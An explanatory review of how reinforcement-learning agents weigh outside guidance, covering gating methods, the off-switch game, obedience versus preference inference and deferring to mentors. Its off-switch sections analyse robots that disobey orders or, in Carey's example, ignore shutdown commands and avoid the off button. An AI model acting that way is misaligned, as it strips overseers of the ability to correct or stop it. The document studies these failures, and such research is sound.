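# State-dependent gating of guidance in reinforcement learning: when an agent should defer

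## Guidance in reinforcement learning and what a gate does

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts, its surroundings change, and it receives a numerical reward, which it uses to adjust its behaviour to collect more reward later. Trial and error is slow, and on a physical robot it can break things, so many systems add outside help, such as a person who takes over the controls, a teacher program that suggests moves, or a written hint. Guidance is any input from outside the agent about how to act.

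Guidance is rarely good in every state. A person steering a robot arm by hand may be excellent at freeing a jammed part but clumsy over the last millimetre of an insertion. A gate is a rule or learned function that sets how much weight the agent gives to guidance in each state.

### The parts of a reinforcement learner

In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a robot arm to push a RAM card, a small memory board, into its slot on a motherboard. Slightly too much force tilts the card in the gripper, and too little leaves it half in.

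The state is the information the agent has at a given moment, here camera images and readings from the arm. The action is the next movement command. The reward is 1 when an image classifier classifies the card as fully in the slot and 0 otherwise. The team typically trained such classifiers on about 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure. The policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions in each state. For the robot, it is a neural network that outputs a probability distribution over movements.

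The agent tries to maximise the sum of future rewards, each multiplied by a discount factor γ for every step of delay. In an example from the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), γ is 0.99, so a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17, which makes succeeding sooner slightly more valuable.

A reward that stays at 0 until the card is in doesn't show whether a nudge to the left halfway through helped. To judge such actions, the agent learns a critic, Q(s,a), which estimates the future reward that follows action a in state s. Training moves Q(s,a) towards r + γQ(s′,a′), where r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state and a′ is the policy's action there. Actor-critic training also shifts the policy (the actor) towards actions with higher Q. Both updates use a replay buffer, a store of past states, actions, rewards and next states that the learner reuses many times.

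Luo and colleagues stored training data in two buffers and drew each batch equally from both. The first buffer started with 20 to 30 human demonstrations, and the second held the robot's experience during training. An operator with a 3D mouse could take control at any moment, and these interventions were added to both buffers, while the robot's own movements went only into the second. After an hour and a half of training, the robot inserted the card in 100% of trials, compared with 29% for a policy that only imitated a comparable amount of human data. Guidance plus reward therefore did far better than guidance alone. The operator acted as the gate by deciding when to intervene. The team reports from experience, without a controlled test, that the policy improved faster when people gave specific corrections and otherwise left the robot to explore.

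### What guidance looks like

In *A Conceptual Framework for Externally-influenced Agents*, Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2021) distinguish information an agent can get by interacting with its environment from information it receives another way. For example, someone who eats berries and falls ill has learned from the environment, while someone whose friend warned them about the berries has used external information.

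*Reinforcement learning with human advice* (Najar and Chetouani, 2020) divides this external information mainly by whether the teacher performs the task. The teacher performs it in a demonstration but not when giving advice. Advice can be general, such as a rule that a football-playing robot should move closer whenever the ball is far away, or specific to the current state. State-specific advice may come before an action, as an instruction, or after it, as feedback. Evaluative feedback rates the action, while corrective feedback supplies a better one. An intervention goes further than a spoken correction because the person's action physically replaces the robot's. The paper also includes hints and answers to the agent's questions.

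These forms of guidance differ in how good they are assumed to be. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) generally treats a demonstration as optimal behaviour, but a correction only has to improve on the stretch of behaviour it corrects, which is easy when the agent is a beginner. *Q-OIL* (2026) analysed human interventions in robot manipulation and found that people step in when progress stalls, that their corrections are suboptimal, and that these corrections can diverge from the learner's policy as training proceeds. A correction that helped early in training may later be worse than the robot's own movement.

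### Three places a gate can sit

An action gate decides whether the agent or its guide acts in a state. It mixes two policies into the one that actually controls the robot, the behaviour policy π_b:

$$\pi_b(\cdot|s) = (1-g(s))\,\pi_{agent}(\cdot|s) + g(s)\,\pi_{guide}(\cdot|s)$$

The guide acts when g(s) = 1, and the agent acts when g(s) = 0. A value of 0.3 means that the guide's policy chooses the whole action on 30% of visits to that state, rather than contributing 30% of every action. Many systems allow only 0 and 1.

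Systems differ in who or what controls this switch. According to the summary of robotics work in *UniIntervene++* (2026), HG-DAgger lets the human supervisor decide when to take over, while ThriftyDAgger bases takeovers on how novel and how risky the state is. In *Policy Optimization under Imperfect Human Interactions with Agent-Gated Shared Autonomy*, Xue, An and Yan train a separate gating program that requests human takeovers. A gate can also work with no person present. *When, Where, and What to Correct* (2026) describes a robot that learns from sparse human corrections to recognise states in which a person would soon have stepped in. In those states, it applies a learned correction to its own movement.

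An update gate works on learning. Training adjusts the policy to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far it is from what the designer wants, and the gate scales the part of the loss that comes from guidance:

$$L = L_{RL} + \beta(s)\,L_{guidance}$$

The second term is often an imitation loss, which pulls the agent's action towards the guide's. The agent learns from reward alone in states where β(s) is near 0 and copies the guide where β(s) is large. The gate affects only what the policy will do next time, so the agent may still choose its current action entirely by itself. *OHP-RL* (Mo, Li and colleagues, 2026) learns such a β(s) from takeovers of a robot arm, and follows a correction as long as the correction is better than the robot's own action.

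A query gate decides whether the agent asks for guidance in a state. In its simplest form, the agent asks if u(s) > τ, where u(s) estimates how useful an answer would be and τ reflects the burden of asking. *Student-Initiated Action Advising via Advice Novelty* (2020) studies a student agent that may ask a teacher for an action only a fixed number of times. Asking at every early step is a strong baseline in this setting because early experience strongly shapes later learning, but a small budget can run out before the agent reaches the states where advice matters most. With a large budget, an agent that has no rule for when to stop asking can take so much advice that its learning suffers. The system must also handle the answers it receives, so it may need an action gate or an update gate in addition to the query gate.

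### Why one fixed weight fails

Suppose the RAM-card robot meets only two situations. In state A, the card has tilted in the gripper and the robot has not learned to recover. The operator's action is worth 1.0 and the robot's 0.2. In state B, the card is lined up and the robot has learned the right downward pressure, which the operator judges less precisely. The operator's action is worth 0.4 and the robot's 0.9. The robot visits both states equally often.

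| Rule | Value in A | Value in B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follow the guide | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.70 |
| Never follow the guide | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.55 |
| Follow half the time | 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.625 |
| Correct gate (follow in A only) | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| Reversed gate (follow in B only) | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.30 |

Any constant weight g gives an average of 0.55 + 0.15g, which never exceeds 0.70. Tuning g cannot close the gap to 0.95, because any change that moves the robot towards the better action in one state moves it away from the better action in the other.

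But a gate that picks the wrong side, as the reversed gate does, is worse than no gate. If a gate picks correctly with probability p in each state, the average is 0.30 + 0.65p, which beats the plain rule of always following the guide only when p exceeds about 0.62. A designer with no reliable way to tell the two states apart should use that constant rule.

The values in the table must include all of an action's later effects as well as its immediate one, as Q(s,a) does. In *Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty*, Joshi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2021) criticized earlier methods for deferring to a human expert one decision at a time, based on immediate predictions. Their method, which uses a model of how states follow one another, achieved a better trade-off between long-term outcomes and the number of deferrals.

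A weight that changes over time does not solve the two-state problem either, because at any given moment it is the same in A and B. *A Comparative Evaluation of Teacher-Guided Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Autonomous Cyber Operations* (2025) trains agents for computer-network defence with a teacher's loss whose weight shrinks gradually during training. This suits a teacher that is useful early and unnecessary later. *TGRL* (Shenfeld, Hong and colleagues, 2023) does not use a preset schedule. It raises the teacher's weight if the agent performs better with the teacher than it would have by learning from reward alone, and lowers it otherwise. This comparison tests whether the teacher helps overall, but does not identify the states in which it helps.

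Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, describe a case in which an agent should not copy its teacher even though the teacher is never wrong. The agent faces four doors. The first gives a reward of 1 but opens only with a fixed code, which the agent could learn by trial and error. Of the other three, one gives a reward of 2 and two give −2, and the good door changes at random from episode to episode. The teacher can see which door is good and always opens it. The agent cannot see this, so imitation teaches it to choose among the three at random, for an average reward of −2/3, when it could get 1 by ignoring the teacher and learning the code.

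Their remedy is an update gate that weights the imitation loss by w(s) and the reinforcement learning loss by 1 − w(s). The weight w(s) is high where an auxiliary network, limited to what the student sees, can reproduce the teacher's action, and low where it cannot. The team studied thirteen simulated tasks and reports that the gate outperformed pure imitation, pure reinforcement learning, and combinations of the two in sequence or in parallel. This is fairly direct evidence that varying the weight by state helps, at least where teacher and student see different things.

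### Over-reliance and under-use

Under-use means ignoring guidance, or not asking for it, when it would have improved the outcome. In the two-state example, a robot that ignores the operator in state A loses 0.8 on every visit.

Over-reliance covers two failures. One is giving guidance weight where the agent's own action would be better, which loses 0.5 per visit when the operator acts in state B. The other is failing to learn to act without guidance. Good results with the guide present can hide this second failure, so only a test without the guide reveals it. A robot with the correct action gate averages 0.95 while the operator is present. If it never learns to recover a tilted card, its own action in A is still worth 0.2 when the operator leaves, and its average drops to 0.55.

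Researchers who study how people use machines have a similar pair of terms. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley classed misuse and disuse of automation as opposite failures, and *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) equates these with over-reliance and under-reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as a person accepting incorrect AI advice, and under-reliance as a person rejecting correct advice. With a guided agent, the machine receives the advice, and the advice is judged against the action the agent would otherwise take. In state B, the operator's action might well be reasonable, but following it is over-reliance because the robot has a better one.

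Even advice that looks harmless can impair learning. In one experiment in *Human-Allied Relational Reinforcement Learning* (2025), researchers gave an agent in a simple game without threats a standing rule to go up whenever it was on a ladder, and its learning deteriorated significantly. In the paper's block-stacking task, an agent that asked an expert for advice only when it was uncertain which action to choose earned consistently higher rewards than an agent without advice. These results are consistent with the case for gating but do not prove it, because they come from different environments and the second compares selective advice with no advice, not with constant advice.

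### Where a gate gets its signal

A designer can write down the values in the two-state table, but a real system has to estimate whether the agent or the guidance is right in a given state, and every signal it could use can be misleading.

The agent's own uncertainty is the easiest signal to obtain for deciding when to defer. If the policy spreads its probability over many actions, or several copies of the network disagree, the agent probably needs help. This signal fails when the agent is confident but wrong. Xue and colleagues point out that uncertainty can be low in a dangerous region after the agent has visited it a few times.

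The guide's record is how often its past guidance in similar states turned out well, so it measures the guide rather than the agent. Bignold and colleagues note that identifying inaccurate information in advance can significantly improve performance. But a record takes time to build, and the guide has none in a new kind of state.

Consistency can be measured without data on outcomes. The gate can give more weight to people's corrections in a state when they all point the same way than when they scatter, though people can also share a bad habit. *BEE* (2026) adds that reliability can vary across the action dimensions of a single correction, so a person's sideways alignment might deserve more weight than their downward push.

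The critic offers the most direct comparison, Q(s, guide's action) against Q(s, agent's action), which is the one in the table. But guidance can distort the critic during training, and a gate that relies on a distorted critic inherits its errors. Luo and colleagues warn operators against repeated long takeovers that end in success, because these make the critic overestimate values, particularly early in training.

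Finally, people can judge the gate itself. Xue and colleagues found that a gate trained to copy people's takeover decisions requested help at a safe moment in a driving simulation, probably because people tend to be overcautious near hazards. They therefore had the gate request help, and the person judged afterwards whether the request was warranted. This gives people time to think and spares them from watching the agent constantly, but it works only to the extent that they are better at judging a takeover than performing one.

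## When deferring pays: the off-switch game and its successors

Handing a decision to a person helps only if the person decides better than the agent would. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) captures this condition in a small mathematical model. A robot is considering a single action on behalf of a person. It aims to maximise her utility, a number for how good an outcome is for her, but it has only a probability distribution over U, the action's worth to her.

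The robot moves first and has three options. It can act without consulting the human, which yields U. It can switch itself off, which yields 0. Or it can propose the action and wait for her to either allow it, which yields U, or press the off switch, which yields 0. This is an action gate with the extra option of doing nothing.

Let π(U) be the probability that she allows an action worth U. The robot's incentive to defer is

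$$\Delta = E[\pi(U)\,U] - \max\{E[U],\,0\}$$

The first term is the value of waiting, and the second is the value of acting or switching off, whichever is better. A rational person allows the action exactly when U is at least 0, so waiting prevents harmful actions without losing good ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that Δ is then never negative, and is strictly positive whenever the robot gives some probability to the action being good and some to its being harmful. This holds even for a robot that is 99% sure the action is good.

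The result depends on her choice tracking U. If she pressed the switch at random, the robot could never do better by waiting than by choosing between acting and stopping itself. A robot that is certain of U has nothing to learn from her, so any chance that she errs makes waiting worse. The paper's example is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible to offer the toddler an off switch, because the car's task is clear and the toddler cannot judge its driving.

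Most people fall somewhere between the toddler and the perfect judge. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled them as noisily rational, meaning that they err mostly when little is at stake: π(U) = 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means more random choices. If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², then

$$\Delta = \sigma^2 E[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\Pr(C)$$

Here π′ is the rate at which her probability of allowing the action rises with the action's value, and C is the event that she overrules the choice the robot would have made alone. Deferring is more valuable when the robot is uncertain and her decision is sensitive to the action's value. It is less valuable when the robot has strong grounds for its choice and she is likely to overrule it anyway.

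### A two-outcome version

A simpler case needs only arithmetic. Suppose the action is worth +1 with probability p and −1 otherwise, and the person misjudges it at rate e in both cases. Acting yields p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. If the robot defers, she allows a good action with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e, so deferring yields

$$p(1-e) - (1-p)e = p - e$$

When p is at least 0.5, acting is at least as good as switching off, so deferring is best exactly when p − e > 2p − 1, which simplifies to e < 1 − p. Since 1 − p is the robot's own chance of being wrong, the robot should defer when the person is less likely to be wrong than it is. When p is below 0.5, switching off is better than acting, so deferring is best when e < p.

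| Robot's chance of being right | Act | Defer, e = 0 | Defer, e = 0.1 | Defer, e = 0.3 | Deferring wins when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.30 | e < 0.40 |
| p = 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.65 | e < 0.05 |

A person who errs 10% of the time should decide in the first row but not in the second, so her error rate alone does not determine whether the agent should defer to her.

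The threshold also depends on how harmful a bad action is. If a bad action has a payoff of −c instead of −1, and acting still beats switching off, deferring wins when e/(1 − e) < c(1 − p)/p. For p = 0.95, increasing c from 1 to 10 raises the limit on e from 0.05 to about 0.34. Someone who is wrong three times in ten is then worth consulting, because she still catches most of the rare, serious mistakes.

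The off-switch game assumes that asking doesn't reduce the agent's reward, but it may. If each question subtracts k from the reward, the condition for deferring in the ±1 game becomes e + k < 1 − p. When p = 0.95, a k of 0.05 cancels the whole gain from consulting even an infallible person.

The robot also has to estimate p and can get it wrong. If e = 0.1, a robot that puts p at 0.95 when it is really 0.6 acts alone and earns 0.2 instead of 0.5. The opposite mistake loses only 0.05. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied an extended game where the robot first receives a noisy signal of what its customer wants, and found that average value peaked when the robot's uncertainty matched the evidence. Exaggerating uncertainty beyond that strengthened the incentive to defer but lowered the value, more sharply when the robot had more actions to choose from. A robot with no idea of the customer's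 preferences cannot pick a sensible action to propose. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) likewise describes a fine balance, in which a robot that is too uncertain defers so much that it is of little use.

### Inferring preferences instead of obeying orders

The off-switch game is a single decision. Over many decisions, the robot can learn what the person wants from her orders, which lowers its error rate. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a robot that follows every order with one that infers the person's preferences from her orders and then takes the action that best fits them. This inference is called inverse reinforcement learning.

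Milli and colleagues defined obedience as the probability that the robot follows an order, and autonomy advantage as the extra reward expected from the robot's choice compared with the ordered action. A robot that always obeys has zero advantage because it always takes the ordered action. They proved that the optimal robot, which averages over the preferences that the orders leave possible, never has a negative advantage, and that it obeys every order only if the person is perfectly rational. The proof covers repeated decisions that do not affect one another and assumes that the robot's model of the person is correct.

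A robot that infers what a person wants can do better than an obedient one because it pools evidence from many orders. For example, a person might always prefer one drink, tea or coffee, but order the wrong one 20% of the time. The robot starts with no idea which she prefers, then sees eight orders for tea and two for coffee. Each order shifts the odds by a factor of four towards the drink ordered, so the odds are now 4⁶, or 4,096 to 1, in favour of tea. If she next orders coffee, the odds fall only to 1,024 to 1, so the robot should still bring tea. An obedient robot would continue to bring the wrong drink 20% of the time.

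In simulations with ten actions and ten features, a robot of this kind reached the maximum possible advantage, and its obedience fell until it followed orders only when they were the best choice. The robot's long-run advantage was larger with people who made more mistakes, but it took longer to reach because their orders were noisier evidence.

Now suppose the two coffee orders were for a guest, and the robot cannot represent guests. It will treat every future coffee order as a slip and bring the guest tea. Milli and colleagues found the same pattern in simulation. A robot missing features that mattered to the person disobeyed more than it should, and its advantage over plain obedience could turn negative. A robot with irrelevant extra features obeyed more than one with the true model, but still reached the maximum advantage. A designer who is unsure what matters to the person should therefore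 include too many features rather than too few.

How a robot infers preferences also matters. It can use the maximum likelihood estimate, the set of preferences that makes the observed orders most probable, ignoring any prior expectations. Milli and colleagues proved that such a robot is at least as obedient to the first order as any other preference-inferring robot. Unlike the optimal robot's behavior, its behavior also stays the same if it has the wrong value of β for a noisily rational person.

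They used the first property to build a check. The robot obeys its first ten orders and, for each one, tests whether it would have obeyed if it had seen only that order. With an adequate model, the share it would have obeyed should be close to 100%. If the share is clearly lower, some orders are inconsistent with any preferences the robot can represent, and the robot keeps obeying from then on. In the simulations, the check improved results when features were missing and did not worsen long-run results when none were. Because this gate applies to the whole model, it cannot identify the particular states in which the model fails.

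### When the agent's own model is wrong

These theorems assume that the robot's beliefs are correct apart from its uncertainty about preferences. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, argues that an off switch is needed precisely when that assumption has failed. (CIRL, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game.)

In Carey's example, a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The person knows which value is correct. In 10% of robots, a programmer's sign error makes the robot value the −50 outcome at +54. These robots always take the risky action, even when ordered not to, because they calculate that it is better in either case. The −50 outcome therefore occurs at least 5% of the time and contributes −2.5 to the average. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the remaining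 cases can contribute at most 1.9, and the game's expected value is negative whatever the person does.

Adding an optional shutdown command does not help. The faulty robot calculates that carrying on is worth at least 2 and stopping is worth 0, so it ignores the command. In the two-outcome game, this robot would put p, its own chance of being right, at 100%. The condition e < 1 − p then becomes e < 0, so no person is reliable enough to be worth deferring to.

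If the designers hard-code the robot to obey shutdown commands, the person can order the safe action and shut the robot down if it takes the risky route anyway, for an average of 0.9. But a faulty robot will avoid the states in which the button works if it can, and the average turns negative again. Giving the robot a large reward for shutting down makes robots without the fault shut down too, so they produce nothing. If the reward instead exactly matches what the robot would have received by continuing from the button state, even a slight benefit from avoiding the button is enough to make the robot avoid it.

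Carey also constructed a case in which the ten-order check fails. Suppose the robot's model treats a good action and a bad one as the same action, and the robot always carries out the bad one. It predicts the person's orders perfectly and passes the check, then does harm indefinitely. If the good action was shutting down, the robot never shuts down.

Carey chose the numbers to make the failure visible, so they do not indicate how common such errors are. The example shows that uncertainty about preferences cannot protect against a mistake outside the range of that uncertainty. Carey recommends a small, separately verified module that can override the robot, combined with a design that gives the robot no reason to remove the module. He considers this feasible but does not specify the design.

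### When each side knows something different

Even if the model is correct and the person is rational, the agent may sometimes be right not to defer. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops the original game's assumption that the person knows everything the machine knows.

In their main example, an AI assistant has obtained code to delete a person's files. The person knows whether her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, while the assistant knows whether the code is legacy (written for 1.0) or modern (written for 2.0). All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

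| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits for approval, she has to judge by the version alone. Running the code yields −1 on average on version 1.0 and +2 on version 2.0, so she blocks it on 1.0 and allows it on 2.0, for an expected payoff of 1. The best joint plan is for the assistant to run legacy code immediately and ask only about modern code, which raises the expected payoff to 7/4.

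Comparing error rates gives the same answer if the person's error rate is the one for the state the assistant observes. With legacy code, she is always wrong, because she blocks it on 1.0, where it works, and allows it on 2.0, where it fails. She is always right with modern code, so her overall error rate of 50% doesn't describe her accuracy in either state.

Garber and colleagues proved that some optimal plan has the assistant always defer if its observations add nothing to what the person already knows, and that some optimal plan has it never defer if the person's observations add nothing to what the assistant knows. In other cases, giving the person more information can make the assistant defer less. In a variant with three system versions, the assistant always waits when she can see only the first digit of the version number. When she can see the full number, the best plan has the assistant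 run one type of code without asking, and the expected payoff rises from 1 to 4/3. The assistant can also defer less when it knows less or can send her more messages, although always deferring is optimal again if it can tell her everything it observes.

This is partly because a request carries information. If the assistant asks only about modern code, she can infer from a request that the code is modern. With optimal play, better information never lowers the joint payoff, so the outcome can improve even as the number of requests falls. Fewer requests also mean less human control, which matters if the assistant's goals or beliefs might be faulty in the way Carey describes. People may also fail to draw the right inference from a request. Garber and colleagues showed that extra information can reduce the payoff when the person ignores what a request implies.

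### Asking a mentor before an irreversible mistake

An agent that is still learning may not know the probabilities that are given in these games. Ordinary reinforcement learning finds them by trying actions, which is unacceptable if one wrong action causes permanent damage. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent with a query gate, meaning it can ask a mentor what to do instead. The goal is to avoid catastrophe nearly as well as the mentor while asking less and less often.

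Each step's payoff is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, so the product of all T payoffs is the overall chance of survival. The agent never observes these probabilities and learns only from the mentor's answers. Regret is the mentor's chance of survival minus the agent's.

Their first theorem shows that if the number of questions grows more slowly than T, the worst-case regret approaches 1 as T grows. In that worst case, the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if its mentor never would. The proof divides the possible situations into many small regions and chooses the safe action in each one independently, so the agent can't use an answer from one region to infer the safe action in another. It never asks in most regions, and its guesses there eventually cause a catastrophe.

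To get a positive result, Plaut and colleagues added two assumptions. The mentor's policy must belong to a known class that is simple enough to learn from examples, in a precise technical sense. And what the mentor does in one state must be nearly as safe in similar states, which they call local generalisation:

$$|\mu(s,\pi^m(s)) - \mu(s,\pi^m(s'))| \le L\,\lVert s-s'\rVert$$

Here μ(s,a) is the probability that action a avoids catastrophe in state s, πᵐ is the mentor's policy, and L is a constant. If s and s′ are close, an agent in s can copy the mentor's action from s′ with little added risk.

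The algorithm runs a standard learner that predicts the mentor's action. The agent follows the prediction if its current state is within a distance ε of an earlier state in which it asked and the mentor chose that same action. Otherwise, it asks and does what the mentor does. It also asks at random now and then to keep the learner accurate.

The learner limits how often the agent picks the wrong action. The distance test limits the risk added by each wrong action to at most Lε, because the mentor chose the same action in a nearby state. As T grows, the algorithm uses a smaller ε, and the total added risk shrinks towards zero.

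The rate of questions can fall because unfamiliar states prompt only a limited number of them. If the mentor confirms the learner's prediction, the surrounding region becomes familiar for that action, and a bounded space has room for only so many such regions. If the mentor contradicts the prediction, the learner has made one of its limited number of errors. Random questions also become rarer. The total number of questions still grows with T, because a smaller ε means more regions to cover, but more slowly than T.

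Avoiding catastrophe is not the same as doing a job well. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extended the guarantee to reward in environments where actions have lasting effects and nobody resets the agent. They compare the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point. An agent that ruins its situation and then makes the best of it therefore still scores badly. Under similar assumptions, both the shortfall in reward and the number of questions grow roughly as

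$$T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$$

where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. The exponent is below 1, so the average shortfall and the rate of questions both go to zero.

They can go to zero very slowly. With n = 1 and constants ignored, the bound allows 1,000 questions in 10,000 steps (10%) and a million in 100 million (1%). With n = 10, the same tenfold drop requires 10²² times as many steps. A robot that works from camera images has far more than ten dimensions unless something compresses them.

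Plaut and colleagues state that the algorithm is not ready for practical use. It needs exact distances between states, which amounts to a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations. A practical query gate has to estimate uncertainty instead, and the guarantee does not cover errors in that estimate. The theorem also guarantees only that the agent will do nearly as well as the mentor, who may be mediocre, whereas the robot of Milli and colleagues can outperform the person.

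The mentor must also be available whenever the agent asks. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) considers an agent that has no mentor but can abstain for a guaranteed payoff of 0, much as the robot in the off-switch game can switch itself off. Acting earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. If every situation is far from anything the agent has experienced, it has no safe way to find out where acting has a positive payoff, and no algorithm can make its average regret go to zero.

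## Trusting human advice in some states and not in others

In the off-switch game, the robot has a model of how often the person errs. An agent learning from an ordinary trainer has to assume or estimate the trainer's error rate, which may differ from state to state.

### Advise: one reliability for every state

*Policy Shaping* (Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, 2013) introduced Advise, an algorithm for an agent that learns from reward while a trainer labels some of its actions "right" or "wrong". Most earlier methods converted such labels into extra reward, whose size designers had to tune by hand. Advise instead treats each label as evidence about which action is best, given a probability C that the trainer labels correctly.

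Let D be the number of "right" labels minus the number of "wrong" labels on an action in a given state. If the action was as likely to be good as bad before any labels, the chance that it is good is

$$\frac{C^D}{C^D + (1-C)^D}$$

With C = 0.8, one "right" label gives 0.8 and three give 0.985. With C = 0.5, the trainer is guessing, and the result stays at 0.5 no matter how many labels the trainer gives.

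For each action, the agent multiplies this chance by the probability its own policy gives that action, then rescales the products to sum to 1. Suppose there are two actions, and the agent's policy gives action 1 a probability of 0.3 and action 2 a probability of 0.7.

| Labels so far (C = 0.8) | Product for action 1 | Product for action 2 | Final probability of action 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 | 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 | 0.30 |
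| Three "right" on action 1 | 0.3 × 0.985 = 0.295 | 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 | 0.46 |
| The same, plus one "wrong" on action 2 | 0.295 | 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 | 0.68 |

After three "right" labels on action 1, the agent still prefers action 2, and more praise for action 1 would not change this. Praise can at most double action 1's factor, from the 0.5 given to an unlabelled action to 1, and the agent's preference for action 2 is stronger than two to one. A single "wrong" label on action 2 reverses the preference.

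*Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (Cederborg, Grover and colleagues, 2015) used this version, which allows a state to have several good actions. Griffith and colleagues assumed in their experiments that each state has exactly one good action, so praise for action 1 also counted against action 2. Under that assumption, the three labels alone would raise the probability of action 1 to about 0.96.

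Advise works as a soft action gate, since the labels in a state determine how far the trainer's opinion shifts the agent's choice there. But C, the assumed probability that a label is correct, is the same in every state, so only the label count varies. If the trainer is right 60% of the time in some difficult state and labels an action "right" three times, the probability that the action is optimal is 0.77, but an agent that assumes C = 0.8 computes 0.985.

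Repeated mistakes make this worse. The formula treats every label as independent evidence, but Cederborg and colleagues note that a person who misjudges an action once may be more likely to misjudge it again. At their setting of C = 0.7, the formula gives a good action a 1.4% chance of being good after five mistaken "wrong" labels.

Griffith and colleagues tested Advise with a simulated trainer on small versions of the video games Pac-Man and Frogger. They scored total reward on a scale where 0 is the score of an agent without feedback. With perfect labels on every action in Pac-Man, Advise scored 0.77 and the best of three rival methods scored 0.58. When only 55% of the labels were correct, Advise scored −0.01, while Control Sharing, which has the agent take the praised action for a while after feedback, scored −2.87. But when only half the actions were labeled and 80% of the labels were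 correct, one rival beat Advise in Pac-Man by 0.25 to 0.13.

Advise had the advantage of being given the trainer's true reliability. In *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2025) removed that advantage by fixing C, the agent's estimate of the trainer's reliability, at 0.8 while the simulated trainer's true reliability was 0.6, 0.4 or 0.2. The agent performed poorly in all three cases.

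Human teachers outperformed a simulated one in a study by Cederborg and colleagues, who had 26 volunteers label recorded Pac-Man games and then trained agents on the labels. On the harder of two boards, the average score during learning was 354 without a teacher, 372 with the simulated teacher and 413 with people. The simulated teacher knew one winning strategy and marked other winning moves "wrong", whereas people could approve of several strategies. The volunteers gave no label 30% of the time, and their labels depended on what they believed silence meant. After the researchers told some of them that Pac-Man would treat silence as approval, the average score with their labels fell to 371.

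### Where people's advice goes wrong

Mountain Car is a standard test for reinforcement learning in which a car too weak to climb a hill directly has to rock back and forth in a valley to build up speed. The best rule is to accelerate in the direction the car is already moving. Researchers know this rule, so they can check every piece of advice against it.

In *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2022) explained the solution to twenty people and then had each of them train a car. Ten gave evaluative advice, agreeing or disagreeing with the car's last action. The other ten gave informative advice, recommending left or right for the next action. Everyone initially had half a second per step to respond.

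The recommendations were almost twice as accurate as the evaluations, and their errors were concentrated in the middle states, where the best action changes direction. Bignold and colleagues attribute these errors to delay rather than ignorance, because advice meant for one state can arrive after the car has entered the next. A late recommendation is usually still correct, since neighbouring states mostly share the same best action, but it is wrong where the best action changes. A late evaluation can be applied to a different action from the one the person was judging. The accuracy of evaluations varied widely across states without an obvious pattern.

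People also advised more often in states at the edges of the range, which the car reaches once it has learned to build up speed, than in the centre. An agent that counts labels would therefore have the most guidance in states it reaches only after it has learned a good deal. The study had ten people per group and one simple task, so its results don't establish how large such differences are elsewhere, but they show that people who have been told the right answer still give advice of uneven quality.

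### Trust computed state by state

*Learning from Unreliable Human Action Advice in Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Scherf, Turan and Koert, 2022) introduces LUNAA, an algorithm that gates human advice by state. It uses three signals, each ranging from 0 (no trust) to 1 (full trust), to estimate how far to trust each recommended action in the state where it is given.

Consistency measures whether the person keeps recommending the same action. The agent stores up to ten recent recommendations for each state. If N_a of the N stored recommendations are for action a, then

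$$c = \max\left(0,\ \frac{2N_a}{N} - 1\right)$$

Eight matching recommendations out of ten give 0.6, and five or fewer give 0. (SiLRI and BEE apply a similar idea to the continuous movements of robot arms.)

Optimality in hindsight rates each recommendation by the highest total reward the agent earned in any episode in which the person gave it. The agent rescales these maximums so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. If the maximums range from −10 to 90, a recommendation with a maximum of 40 scores 0.5.

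Behavioural cues suggest whether the person is unsure. A slow response lowers the score, and so does a lot of facial movement, which software measures from video. Unlike the other two signals, these cues can reveal bad advice in the first episode.

LUNAA sets trust to the lowest of the three scores, so one bad score is enough to make the agent distrust the advice. The agent also has a confidence q in its own policy, which is the same in every state and rises on a preset schedule. In terms of the action gate g(s), the probability of following the person is

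$$g(s) = \min(c,\ o,\ b,\ 1-q)$$

where o is the hindsight score and b the behavioural one. For example, if c = 1, o = 0.9, b = 0.3 and q = 0.2, the agent follows the advice 30% of the time and otherwise uses its own policy. Once q reaches 0.9, it follows even fully trusted advice only 10% of the time. When the person is silent, the agent applies the same rule to the advice it remembers for that state.

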